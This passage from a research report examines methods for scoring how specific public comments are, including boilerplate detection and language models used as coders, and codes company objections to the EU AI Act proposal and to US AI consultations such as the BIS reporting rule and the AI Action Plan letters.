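Three people without special expertise also rated 40 sentences from each of the GitHub and Ansible collections. SpeciTeller's rank correlation with their combined ratings was 0.72 for GitHub and 0.48 for Ansible. The choice of sentences may have raised these correlations, because they came from the top, middle and bottom of SpeciTeller's own scores, and very different sentences are easier to rank than similar ones. The raters also agreed poorly with one another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance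 level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.07 and 0.49 for pairs of raters on GitHub and between about 0.20 and 0.30 on Ansible. If people can't agree on how specific a technical sentence is, it is hard to know what the software's scores should match. This is one reason to ask coders narrower questions, such as whether a comment names a provision.

### Boilerplate and shared phrases

Instead of looking for specific language, software can look for its opposite, text that many companies share. Aikawa and Yoshida count a phrase as boilerplate if it is eight words long and appears in at least 30 per cent of all companies' reports in a given year. Any sentence that contains such a phrase counts as formulaic:

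boilerplate share = words in formulaic sentences ÷ all words

By this measure, about a third of the text in Japanese risk sections was boilerplate, both before and after the reform. In their study of US annual reports, Dyer and colleagues identified boilerplate by looking for four-word phrases that appeared in at least 75 per cent of documents. Aikawa and Yoshida suggest that the thresholds differ because software splits Japanese text into units smaller than English words. Whatever the reason, researchers have to choose the thresholds again for each kind of document.

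The method is risky to use on comments because they differ from annual reports. It detects shared wording rather than a lack of substance, and writers express the complaint about stifling innovation in dozens of ways. Comment A is generic, but it would probably score zero for boilerplate because no other writer is likely to use eight of its words in the same order.

The opposite mistake is also likely. If a third of commenters quote the same sentence of a proposed rule to object to it, the software will treat the quotation as boilerplate, even though quoting the provision is one of the most specific things a commenter can do. The same could happen when a trade association drafts replacement wording and dozens of members paste it into their letters. Removing passages that match the proposed rule would fix the first problem. The second is harder because the wording is both specific and copied,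 so researchers should record specificity and copying separately.

Aikawa and Yoshida also measure "stickiness", or how much of last year's report a company reuses. The software pairs the most similar sentences in the two reports, counts the characters that must change to turn one report into the other, and compares that count with the reports' total length. The score is 1 when nothing has changed. Average stickiness fell from 0.957 to 0.922 after the reform, so companies still reused most of their text. The same calculation could show whether a company sent nearly the same letter to several agencies that had asked different questions. A high score would be fairly good evidence that the letter was generic, and it wouldn't depend on what other companies wrote.

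### Language models as coders

Unlike the tools above, a language model can answer questions about a comment, such as whether it proposes different wording. The answers would be less useful if they depended on which model a researcher chose.

Boustanifar and Mansouri tested this on the earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. In November 2025, they chose seven inexpensive models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model received the same answers by executives, about 3,900 words per call, and the same instructions for producing 13 measures. Two of these measured specificity. One was an overall score from 0 to 1. The other was a version of Hope, Hu and Lu's ratio, which the model had to calculate by counting the specific words and dividing by the total number of words.

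| Measure | Mean rank correlation between models | Reliability of ranking, seven-model average (G) | Reliability of level, seven-model average (Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Overall specificity | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Mean of all 13 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The models agreed least on the ratio, even though it has an explicit rule. They differed at both steps of the calculation. The median number of specific words per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models were even worse at counting all the words, with totals that ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice as many. DeepSeek's responses show that it estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri put in the true word counts, the mean correlation between models doubled from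 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from errors in the total word count, which ordinary code can calculate correctly.

#### What averaging repairs

Averaging several models' scores should cancel some of their individual quirks. To see how much, Boustanifar and Mansouri split the variation in scores into three parts. C is the variation between calls that the models agree on, P comes from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and R is everything left over. For an average of seven models, the two reliability figures in the table are:

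G = C ÷ (C + R/7)

Φ = C ÷ (C + P/7 + R/7)

G measures how reliably the average score ranks the calls. It excludes P, because a model that scores every call too high doesn't change their order. Φ measures how consistent the score itself would be with a different set of models.

For the specificity ratio, C is 3.9 per cent of the variation, P is 68.3 per cent and R is 27.9 per cent. With seven models, G is therefore 3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 27.9 ÷ 7), or 0.49. By the same formula, it would take about 29 such models to raise G to 0.80, the benchmark that Boustanifar and Mansouri use. C is much higher for the overall specificity score, at 42.4 per cent, and seven models are enough to rank the calls well.

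So averaging several models' overall scores could probably show which of two groups of comments was more specific. It would be less reliable for showing that 40 per cent of comments passed some threshold, or for comparing scores with those of a study that had used other models. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the models share. If all seven wrongly gave comment C a high score, the average would be stable but still inaccurate.

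The choice of model can also change a study's conclusions. Boustanifar and Mansouri found a statistically significant link between the specificity ratio and share price movements using scores from the Mistral and OpenAI models, but not using scores from the other five. The models' confidence did not help identify reliable scores, since agreement between models fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48, when the researchers kept only the cases in which both models were relatively confident.

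Boustanifar and Mansouri got better results when they repeated the test on 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' models on the specificity ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.61. The models' results also came closer to those of ordinary entity-counting software, mainly because the models had become better at counting. None of the models in either test could use external tools, and a model that can run a word counter would not have to estimate word counts.

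#### Disagreement about public comments

Earnings calls are very different from comments on regulation. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) used 1,260 real comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. They asked four models to identify each comment's stance and main argument, which tests topic rather than specificity.

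The models identified stance well, matching the researchers' labels for support or opposition 91 to 96 per cent of the time in a sample of 150 comments. Identifying the main argument was much harder. When the models could use any label, all four agreed on only 1.4 per cent of comments, even after software had grouped labels with similar meanings. When they chose from a list of 17 categories from earlier expert work, full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent, and the models matched the researchers' choice between 41 and 70 per cent of the time.

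For example, a convenience store worker objected to a required number of units on display because perishable food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, because the burden the comment describes is waste. Najera and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is information about the comment, and that agencies should preserve the different readings instead of averaging them.

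That is persuasive for themes but less so for the checklist elements. A comment's main theme may have several good descriptions, but whether the comment names a provision usually has only one right answer. If two models disagree on that, one of them has probably made a mistake, or the coding rules are unclear. Either way, disagreement is an easy way to find the comments that a person should read.

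Najera and colleagues also had a person label 40 comments alongside the models and then reconsider after seeing the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 of the 40. Twelve of the new labels matched ideas already in the models' output. The exact numbers are weak evidence because they come from one annotator and one docket, but they are a good reason to have human coders give their own labels before seeing a model's.

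### Quotations as a check on labels

Requiring evidence for every label makes a model's coding easier to check. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Traceable by Design* for 4,322 submissions to the European Commission about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law.

Their software turned PDF attachments into text and split them into paragraphs, but kept answers typed into the web form whole. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, then read each passage separately and listed the topics it raised, using either seven set categories or new words. For every topic, the model had to copy at least one quotation verbatim. The software then searched for each quotation in the original passage. The process produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations, and 99.1 per cent of the quotations matched the source.

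That figure shows that the model rarely invented quotations, but not that its labels were right, and Bertaglia and colleagues leave the quality of the topics to future work. For example, a model could accurately copy "supports balanced rules" from comment C and wrongly record that the company had asked for a change. In a real case of this kind from the earnings calls, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models both cited the same discussion of tariffs on a call by the retailer Best Buy, but one scored the company 0.75 for political risk and the other scored it zero.

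Matching quotations also can't show what the model missed. A person can check a "yes" in seconds by reading the quoted passage, but a "no" has no passage to check, so someone has to read a sample of whole comments to find the omissions. Bertaglia and colleagues' match rate also includes approximate matches, which might let "12 hours" pass for "72 hours". A study of specificity should require every number and section reference to match exactly.

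Some text never reached the model. The software scored each paragraph from a PDF and normally skipped those that scored below 0.50:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty

The filter was meant to remove debris such as page numbers and garbled tables, but its formula favours long paragraphs and penalises digits, so it tends to give a low score to text like "Change 72 hours to 30 days in section 4(b)." Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the score works poorly on tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements. Losing such text may be tolerable in a study of topics, since a company usually raises a topic more than once, but in a study of specificity the filter would delete some of the best evidence before any model processed it. It would also do this only to organisations that attached PDFs.

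### Validating a score for AI comments

None of the studies described here has tested a specificity score on companies' comments about AI. A credible test would start with at least two human coders applying the checklist to several hundred objections, without seeing the company's name, each other's answers or any model's answers. The sample should include short comments and cover each type of consultation. It should not be chosen using the score under test, as the sentences from the software manuals were.

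The researchers should then report agreement for each element separately, using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rather than simple percentages. Suppose that each coder finds a figure for the size of the harm in 10 per cent of objections, and that they agree in 90 per cent of cases. By chance alone they would agree in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both would usually answer "no". Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the coders can't improve on that after discussing the rules and trying a new sample, the element needs a clearer definition before anyone automates it.

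Next, several models from different developers would code the same objections and supply a quotation for every "yes" or "partly". An ordinary script should do the counting and check that the section numbers exist in the proposed rule. For each element, the researchers would report how many of the human coders' "yes" answers each model found and how many of the model's own "yes" answers were correct. Rare elements need a large sample. If only 40 objections include a cost figure and a model finds 32 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 92 per cent.

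A model's error rates must also be similar across the groups that a study compares. Suppose half of all objections name a provision, among large and small companies alike. A model finds 90 per cent of these when a large company's lawyer has written "section 4(b)", but only 70 per cent when the owner of a small firm has written "the three-day rule". The study would report 45 per cent for large companies and 35 per cent for small ones, even though the true rates are equal. Researchers can detect this problem only by checking the model against human coders separately for each group.

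A useful final test is to edit comments and check whether their scores change as expected. Deleting "Section 4(b)" from comment B should lower its score for the provision but not its scores for the other five elements. Adding comment C to the end of comment B should change nothing, but the entity ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.22. Scoring each element separately makes such failures easy to trace, whereas a single total would show only that some score had changed. Researchers should repeat these tests whenever they change the model or the prompt, and publish which version of each produced their results.

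## What companies wrote about the EU AI Act

Two research teams have analysed hundreds of comments on European AI regulation. One measured what respondents wanted from the law, and the other how similar their wording was. Neither measured specificity, so finding out how specific the objections were requires reading individual comments.

### What business wanted in 2020

Tallberg and colleagues gave each of the 505 respondents in their White Paper sample two scores, each the simple average of six answers on the survey's scale from 1 to 5. The first score measured concern that AI might, for example, endanger safety, discriminate or make decisions nobody can explain. The second measured support for strict rules, based on how important the respondent considered mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability.

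| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic bodies | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses scored lowest on both measures but still rated mandatory rules above 4 on average. Technology companies were about 0.4 points less concerned about AI than other businesses, a difference that was only borderline significant. They supported strict rules about as much as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a gap that could easily be chance).

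Tallberg and colleagues also expected business and other respondents to differ more in countries with strong AI industries. They reasoned that companies there are better placed to benefit from an integrated European AI market, while NGOs and unions are more likely to have already seen problems with AI. They measured an industry's strength with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators such as the number of AI companies per person. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. In their model, a business's concern about AI is about 4.1 in a country that scores 0 on the index and 3.8 in one that scores 10, while its support for strict rules falls from 4.4 to 4.1. These changes are modest on a five-point scale, and the survey data can't show whether they happened for the reasons the researchers proposed.

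A stated preference doesn't show how concrete a company's views are, or which rules it would accept. A company that rated rules on training data at 5 could have objected a year later to the particular rule the Commission wrote, without changing its mind.

The written answers that Tallberg and colleagues quote vary in specificity. The aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation seemed to emphasize concerns more than opportunities, but this doesn't identify anything an official could change. The Computer & Communication Industry Association Europe named a specific policy, strict liability for AI, and argued that it would raise development costs and have a "chilling effect on innovation". The researchers chose these quotations to illustrate positions, so the quotations can't show whether specific or vague answers were more common.

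### What similar wording can show

*Mining EU consultations through AI* (Di Porto, Fantozzi and colleagues, 2024) compared 830 responses to the proposals for the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and measured their similarity in two ways. The lexical method compares the words in the responses, giving most weight to words that are frequent in one response but rare in the others. The semantic method uses the language model BERT to turn each text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if their words differ.

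Responses from small and medium companies had little in common by either method for any of the three laws, although the Commission had treated these companies as one opinion group. Citizens also differed from consumer associations on the Digital Services Act. Di Porto and colleagues worried that wrong groupings can make a position look like a majority view when it isn't. Di Porto (2022) had earlier suggested in *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders* that grouping comments by their language could also give poorly organised groups more of a voice.

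Similarity is a poor measure of specificity. Two companies' comments can be similar because both vaguely ask for "proportionate" rules, or differ because each makes a specific proposal to redraft a different article. Low similarity among small companies could therefore mean that they described many different practical problems, or only that they worded their complaints differently. A reader would need to see the passages behind each position to tell these cases apart, but the method compares whole documents and, as Bertaglia and colleagues point out, doesn't identify those passages.

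### Six responses to the 2021 proposal

This section applies the six-element checklist to objections in six responses. Only IBM (2021) is an individual company. Banks and other financial firms responded through AFME's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Seven national AI associations responded through the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Bitkom (2021) represents Germany's digital industry, and DIGITALEUROPE (2021) represents Europe's. BSA represents makers of business software, including IBM and Microsoft.

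These six responses are examples of specific and vague objections. They don't show how common either kind is, because there are only six and they are not a random sample of the 304 submissions the Commission received. DIGITALEUROPE's paper may not be one of those submissions, since it is dated four days after the feedback period closed. The codes in the tables below come from a single reading, so a second coder might well change some of the "partly" marks.

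#### The definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. Annex I listed machine learning at point (a), logic-based methods such as expert systems at point (b), and statistical, search and optimisation methods at point (c). All six organisations objected that this definition would cover too much ordinary software.

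| Element | AFME | IBM | Bitkom | DIGITALEUROPE | BSA | European AI Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System or activity affected | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| How the harm arises | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Size of the harm | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Support offered | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Replacement wanted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

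AFME gives the best example. It argues that point (c) could count simple arithmetic as AI, such as when a firm calculates the average time its staff take to close a task, and how much that time varies, to decide who gets the next one. The proposal placed few duties on low-risk systems, but AFME notes in a separate section of its response that the list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers. Together, these points suggest that a basic scheduling calculation could be regulated as high-risk AI. AFME gets only "partly" in the table for how the harm arises because its objection to the definition is scored alone, which is a drawback of scoring objections separately.

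IBM argued that a tool like its own Watson Studio, which customers use to build AI systems, is a building block and should fall outside the Act's definition of AI until someone uses it to make a system with a purpose. It also pointed out that a satellite navigation system produces outputs that influence its surroundings without using AI. IBM proposed a definition that would cover only software whose outputs the developer cannot fully predict.

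Bitkom asked the Commission to delete two phrases from Annex I, "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches". The change would be easy to make, but officials would have to work out for themselves which software it would exempt. BSA wanted the definition to cover only software that is "genuinely AI", and the European AI Forum wanted it limited to "real AI applications". Neither phrase helps a drafter, because the dispute is about what counts as real AI.

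The European AI Forum's comment scores lowest in the table, but it makes a substantive point that weakens the more precise proposals. The Forum warned that companies could carry out prohibited or high-risk uses with technology outside the definition, and it wanted the law to cover methods with an equivalent effect. For example, a program that rejects job applicants by fixed rules is fully predictable to its developer, so IBM's wording would exempt it. AFME's wording would too, because it excludes "deterministic and predictable" systems. Yet the program could treat applicants as unfairly as a machine-learning system.

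A comment can propose a specific replacement in one sentence if it points to existing text. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) did this by recommending the definition of AI written by the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group on AI.

#### "Free of errors"

Article 10(3) of the proposal required the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". AFME called this requirement "likely to be unachievable" in its summary, while Bitkom did not object. The other four organisations objected, some in much more detail than others.

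| Element | IBM | DIGITALEUROPE | BSA | European AI Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System or activity affected | No | Partly | No | No |
| How the harm arises | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Size of the harm | No | No | No | No |
| Support offered | Partly | No | No | No |
| Replacement wanted | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

IBM did not explain why error-free data is impossible, presumably because it thought this was obvious. It did recognize that the demand for perfect data might already have been softened by Article 9, under which companies' risk management should take account of the state of the art. IBM asked the Commission to make this explicit and proposed a sentence under which data would be "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards".

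DIGITALEUROPE did the reverse, giving three reasons but proposing no wording. It argued that what counts as relevant or representative data depends on how customers use a system, and that nobody agrees on what "complete" means or how to achieve it. It also argued that developers sometimes need to train a system on flawed data so that it can handle flawed data in use. The last reason is the most useful to an official, because it implies that obeying the rule could make some systems worse. An example of such a system would have strengthened it. An official would have needed both organisations' papers to have a fairly complete case.

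BSA wanted the article to focus "more on process and outcome", and it noted that methods for meeting several of the requirements were still being researched. It proposed no wording, although its member IBM had. Associations may find it harder to agree on exact wording because many members have to accept it. That can't fully explain the difference, since AFME and Bitkom are also associations and both proposed exact changes to the definition.

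The European AI Forum called Article 10(3) "unrealistic", arguing that even representative data can mislead and any data set can lead to bias. That is a reason to doubt that the rule would prevent bias, but it doesn't show that companies couldn't comply.

None of these ten objections includes a figure for the size of the harm. A company could have reported how many errors it usually finds in a training set, or how much it costs to check the set. DIGITALEUROPE came closest when it predicted "extremely high" compliance costs elsewhere in its paper and suggested that they could resemble those of the EU's data protection law, but it gave no amount for either. Firm figures would have been hard to produce before companies had to comply with the Act, but a company could have given an estimate for a single product.

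#### One letter, several levels of detail

IBM was much less specific about AI in employment. It warned that classifying all human resources software as high-risk "will stifle innovation" and asked the Commission to distinguish between uses, but didn't name any that should be exempt. On the same part of the proposal, AFME asked that software used in promotion and dismissal be high-risk only if it made explicit recommendations about them, and that purely operational task allocation be exempt. BSA gave the example of software that routes phone calls.

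IBM also argued that 24 months was too little time before the Act applied, because technical standards had to be ready and the bodies that assess products had to hire and train staff. It named the article but didn't say how many months would be enough.

IBM would rank among the most specific commenters if judged only by its section on the definition, and among the vaguest if judged only by its section on employment. A study should therefore sample objections from every part of a letter.

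### How the wording changed

The final Act softened the earlier, unqualified requirement that data be error-free. Several people had already suggested ways to do this. A joint letter published by the Polish employers' association ZPP (2021) called the requirement an "impossible standard" and proposed two alternative phrases. The law firm Baker Botts quotes the version that the European Parliament adopted in 2023, and *Article 10* gives the final text.

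| Text | Wording on errors |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | "free of errors and complete" |
| IBM, 2021 | "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards" |
| ZPP joint letter, 2021 | "best efforts" or "industry standards" |
| Parliament's version, 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |

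Parliament's version contains the same four words as IBM's. Parliament may have copied them, but matching words are weak evidence of influence because both may have used the same source. For example, IBM and BSA asked in nearly identical language for certain software suppliers to be exempt from the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed. Both had taken their list of suppliers from Recital 60 of the Commission's proposal.

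Member governments also asked for changes. The Council of the EU had them enter their comments in a table beside the Commission's text by 26 October 2021, and Denmark was among those that responded. The Commission's draft already contained part of the eventual compromise, in a recital stating that data should be free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". The later section on whether specific comments change rules discusses what would be better evidence of influence.

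Under IBM's wording, a company could comply by checking its data the way its industry normally does, even if those checks were poor and many errors remained. The final wording still sets a standard for the data themselves, though it seems to allow errors that a company could not have removed. Recording only that companies asked for a softer rule and got one would miss this difference.

The definition of AI changed more. The final version, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, has no list of techniques. It covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and mentions autonomy and the ability to adapt after deployment. AFME had asked for the definition to include both inference and autonomy. But the final text closely follows the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and both Parliament and the Council had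 moved towards that definition by mid-2023. The final text includes neither IBM's test of whether the developer can predict the outputs nor the expert group's wording that BusinessEurope wanted.

The removal of the list can mislead anyone who compares comments over time, because "Annex I" meant the list of AI techniques in 2021 but is a list of EU product laws in the final Act. Software that checks whether a comment cites a real provision therefore has to use the version of the text that the commenter was reading.

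### Before and after there was a text

Objections became more concrete in some ways after the Commission published its proposal, because companies could then name provisions and offer replacement wording. Their explanations seem to have improved less, and all ten objections coded above still lacked figures for the size of the harm.

In its 2020 submission on the White Paper, Google explained how a requirement could cause harm and gave an example, although there was no legal text to cite yet. According to the Reuters report by Foo (2020), Google wrote 45 pages and asked for "practical, principles-based rules which build on existing legislation", wording that could apply to almost any law. But it also argued that mandatory requirements for training data could conflict with privacy and copyright law and slow the use of AI in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

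Microsoft summarised its responses in two blog posts. In *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (2020), Microsoft commended the Commission's initiative and shared its goal of encouraging AI that "advances trust and respects European values". In *A Balancing Act* (2021), it gave the example of a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. The restaurant might use the service to find praise in customer reviews, which carries little risk, or to scan job applicants' CVs, which could affect their rights. The supplier often can't see how the service is used. Microsoft therefore asked the Commission to add the role of "deployer" to the Act and to move a reference to technology suppliers from Recital 60 into the main text. The final Act uses the term "deployer", which BSA had also recommended.

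AFME is a partial exception to this pattern. In September 2020, seven months before the Commission published its own definition of AI, AFME proposed a full definition adapted from the expert group's. A company could evidently suggest wording without a draft law. With the 2021 proposal, AFME could go further and identify the two points in Annex I that it wanted removed.

Early comments may be less specific than later ones partly because organisations had less time to write them. DIGITALEUROPE described its August 2021 paper as an initial assessment and promised "concrete recommendations at a later stage". Bitkom published four pages of principles the same month and commented on individual articles and their wording the following January (Bitkom, 2022). A researcher who collected only the responses from the official feedback period would make such organisations look vaguer than they were.

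#### Consultations on how to apply the Act

By 2025 companies were commenting on a law already in force. That spring the Commission consulted on general-purpose models and proposed numerical thresholds for the computing power used in training, so companies could suggest different numbers. That summer it consulted on high-risk systems and asked for practical examples, which directly invited companies to name the systems affected. Nobody seems to have coded the replies to either consultation for specificity.

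The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the AI Act's high-risk obligations, partly because the technical standards were late. In 2021 IBM could only predict that standards might not be ready in time, but by 2025 a company could name the missing standard and the product that needed it. Comments on the Omnibus could therefore be more specific than IBM's, regardless of the commenters' skill or candour.

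#### Medical devices, 2021 to 2026

Medical device makers have raised the same objection to several versions of the Act. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2021), warned that the definition of AI would make any medical device software high-risk. Manufacturers already had to comply with EU device law, and the association feared they would need to get approval from two assessment bodies and keep two sets of technical documents.

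In December 2022, MedTech Europe (2022) commented on particular provisions of the Council's revised text, including Recital 54a, which refers to device law, and Article 2(3), on the Act's scope. The association showed that the recital could be read in three ways. Device law might take priority because it is specific to the product, the AI Act might because it is specific to AI, or the more detailed requirement might apply in each case. This objection is useful because an official can resolve it by choosing one reading and writing it into the text. MedTech Europe could not have raised it in 2021 because the revised recital did not yet exist.

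Henkel and Schipmann, of the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers, later attached examples of contradictions between the AI Act and medical device law to a letter in the German parliament's lobby register. They wanted the existing rules on AI in device law to become part of the AI Act, to avoid double regulation.

A later Commission proposal to revise medical device law would also change Annex I of the AI Act, so that the Act's requirements would no longer apply to these devices as they do now. The German Medical Association (2026), which represents doctors rather than industry, responded with a table that sets its amendment beside the Commission's text. It insists that the change must not take effect before new rules on AI in medical devices do. Otherwise, it argues, neither set of requirements would apply for a time, creating legal uncertainty and reducing protection for patients.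 The association identifies the provision and the devices affected, explains the harm step by step and supplies replacement text, but like the companies in 2021, it does not quantify that harm.

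## What companies wrote to NIST and other US agencies

Many passages in companies' answers to US consultations on AI are vague, but companies also wrote in detail about some existing federal procedures. Most of the consultations gave them no legal text to comment on, which is one reason to expect vaguer answers than their comments on the AI Act proposal. The codes below again come from a single reading.

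### A proposed rule on reporting

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed to collect reports from developers of the most advanced AI models and from companies with large computing clusters (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The reports would be quarterly, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that developers would have to report how they built their models, who owned them and how they protected them from attack.

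The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) opened its comment by objecting that the department had not justified quarterly reports and asking for annual ones. The request earns a "yes" for the provision and for the replacement, since an official could make the change by altering one word. But in the opening, the Chamber doesn't give the cost of a report or consider what officials would miss if developers reported only once a year. The second omission matters because the case for frequent reports depends on how fast models change.

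Two technology trade associations, CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), also commented. The Chamber has a broad membership, few of whom train models of this size, so any cost figures would have had to come from a handful of companies. The proposal was based mainly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded when he returned to office in January 2025. The new administration then asked the public for ideas.

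### The AI Action Plan letters

In February 2025, the White House asked which actions its AI Action Plan should include. OpenAI (2025) replied with 15 pages and Anthropic (2025) with 10. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has 12 pages. The codes in this section cover only these three companies. The evidence for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft comes from summaries, mainly Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* (a Georgetown University student paper) and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Summaries can leave out the kind of detail the checklist covers.

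NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* explains that the office that published the responses worked to remove proprietary information first. Missing cost figures may reflect confidentiality. OpenAI and Google both stated that their letters contained no proprietary information.

#### Selling to the government

OpenAI was most specific about FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services that federal agencies use. It wrote that approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. It proposed a faster route and listed possible criteria, including US incorporation, a recent test by outside security specialists, and an in-house model that ranks in the top 20 on a recognised evaluation. It also suggested a temporary waiver that could give agencies new AI services about 12 months earlier.

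OpenAI gave no source for the durations, but an official could check them against the programme's records. An official could also spot two problems with the criteria that a request for "faster approvals" would have hidden. The evaluation OpenAI gave as an example, MMLU, tests general knowledge, not security. Requiring companies to have their own model would also favour OpenAI over smaller firms that build on other companies' models.

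Google wanted guidance on "more streamlined, automated, and responsive authorization processes" under the same programme. It gave no durations or criteria, but elsewhere it proposed requiring agencies to reuse one another's approvals.

#### Energy and permits

OpenAI asked for "categorical exclusions" from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. It wanted quicker permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors that would power AI. OpenAI identified a law, a legal tool and the projects affected, but its reasoning was weaker. Categorical exclusions are for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. OpenAI's example was a national security waiver justified by global competition, which has no bearing on whether a project affects the environment.

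Meta made a narrower request. According to Dinesh, it asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and a streamlined process under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers filling in wetlands and other waters. Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) shows that the White House included versions of both companies' ideas in the final Plan.

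OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and other equipment. It named the title of the Act and four types of equipment. It did not mention whose orders would be delayed, which an official would need to know before agreeing.

In its letter, Anthropic set a precise target for the industry of 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, and projected that training a single leading model would by then require about five gigawatts. To reach the target, it proposed measures including "accelerating reviews, enforcing timelines" and better coordination between agencies, but it didn't name a statute or identify which rule stood in the way. Google likewise asked for "transmission and permitting reform" without naming a law to reform.

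#### State laws

Several companies complained about a "patchwork" of state AI laws and asked for federal law to override it. OpenAI counted "781 and counting" bills introduced that year and warned that they risked "bogging down innovation". The count includes many bills that would never pass and, as IAPP points out, some that had no requirements for the private sector. The only bill OpenAI named was California's SB 1047, on the safety of the most advanced models, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024. It could have named Colorado's AI law, which was due to take effect the following year.

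Besides slower innovation, OpenAI gave one other reason for objecting to state AI laws, which was that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. But that is true of almost any American law, so it doesn't show what is wrong with state AI laws in particular. OpenAI was clearer about the remedy, which was to exempt companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on the security of frontier models (the most advanced ones). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this would require an act of Congress.

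Google was even vaguer, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment" without naming a state, law or duty. From the summaries, other companies seem to have written in similar terms. According to Dinesh, Amazon called diverging standards a "substantial risk" and Microsoft argued that fragmentation diverts resources from innovation to compliance. PYMNTS reports that Meta, Uber and JPMorgan Chase also objected to differing state rules.

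Companies that complain about a patchwork of laws are claiming that the laws conflict or duplicate one another. To support that claim, a company should at least name two laws that require different things of the same product. Neither OpenAI nor Google did so, and no such pair appears in the summaries.

Anthropic did not complain about state AI laws. It wrote that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks. This comment is not specific, because Anthropic proposed no test and no threshold for the evidence. It is still substantive, because officials could not have assumed that a company would volunteer for such a duty.

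#### Chip exports

The companies had an existing rule to respond to when they commented on exports. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips middle-tier countries could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, remove the caps and move more countries into the top tier. Countries would qualify by committing to "democratic AI principles", but OpenAI didn't name any countries or say how to judge whether a country had kept its commitment.

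Anthropic wanted tighter controls and went into more detail. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and these orders did not count towards the caps. Anthropic saw a smuggling risk and asked for a lower threshold. It gave no number but proposed that a named government committee choose one after weighing smuggling against legitimate trade. It also asked for controls on the H20, a chip made for sale to China. It said the H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training but excels at generating text, which newer training methods rely on.

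Google objected that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, without describing them. It promised a more detailed analysis by the rule's own comment deadline in May. So a company may be vague in one docket because it plans to give the details in another.

#### Patents and copyright

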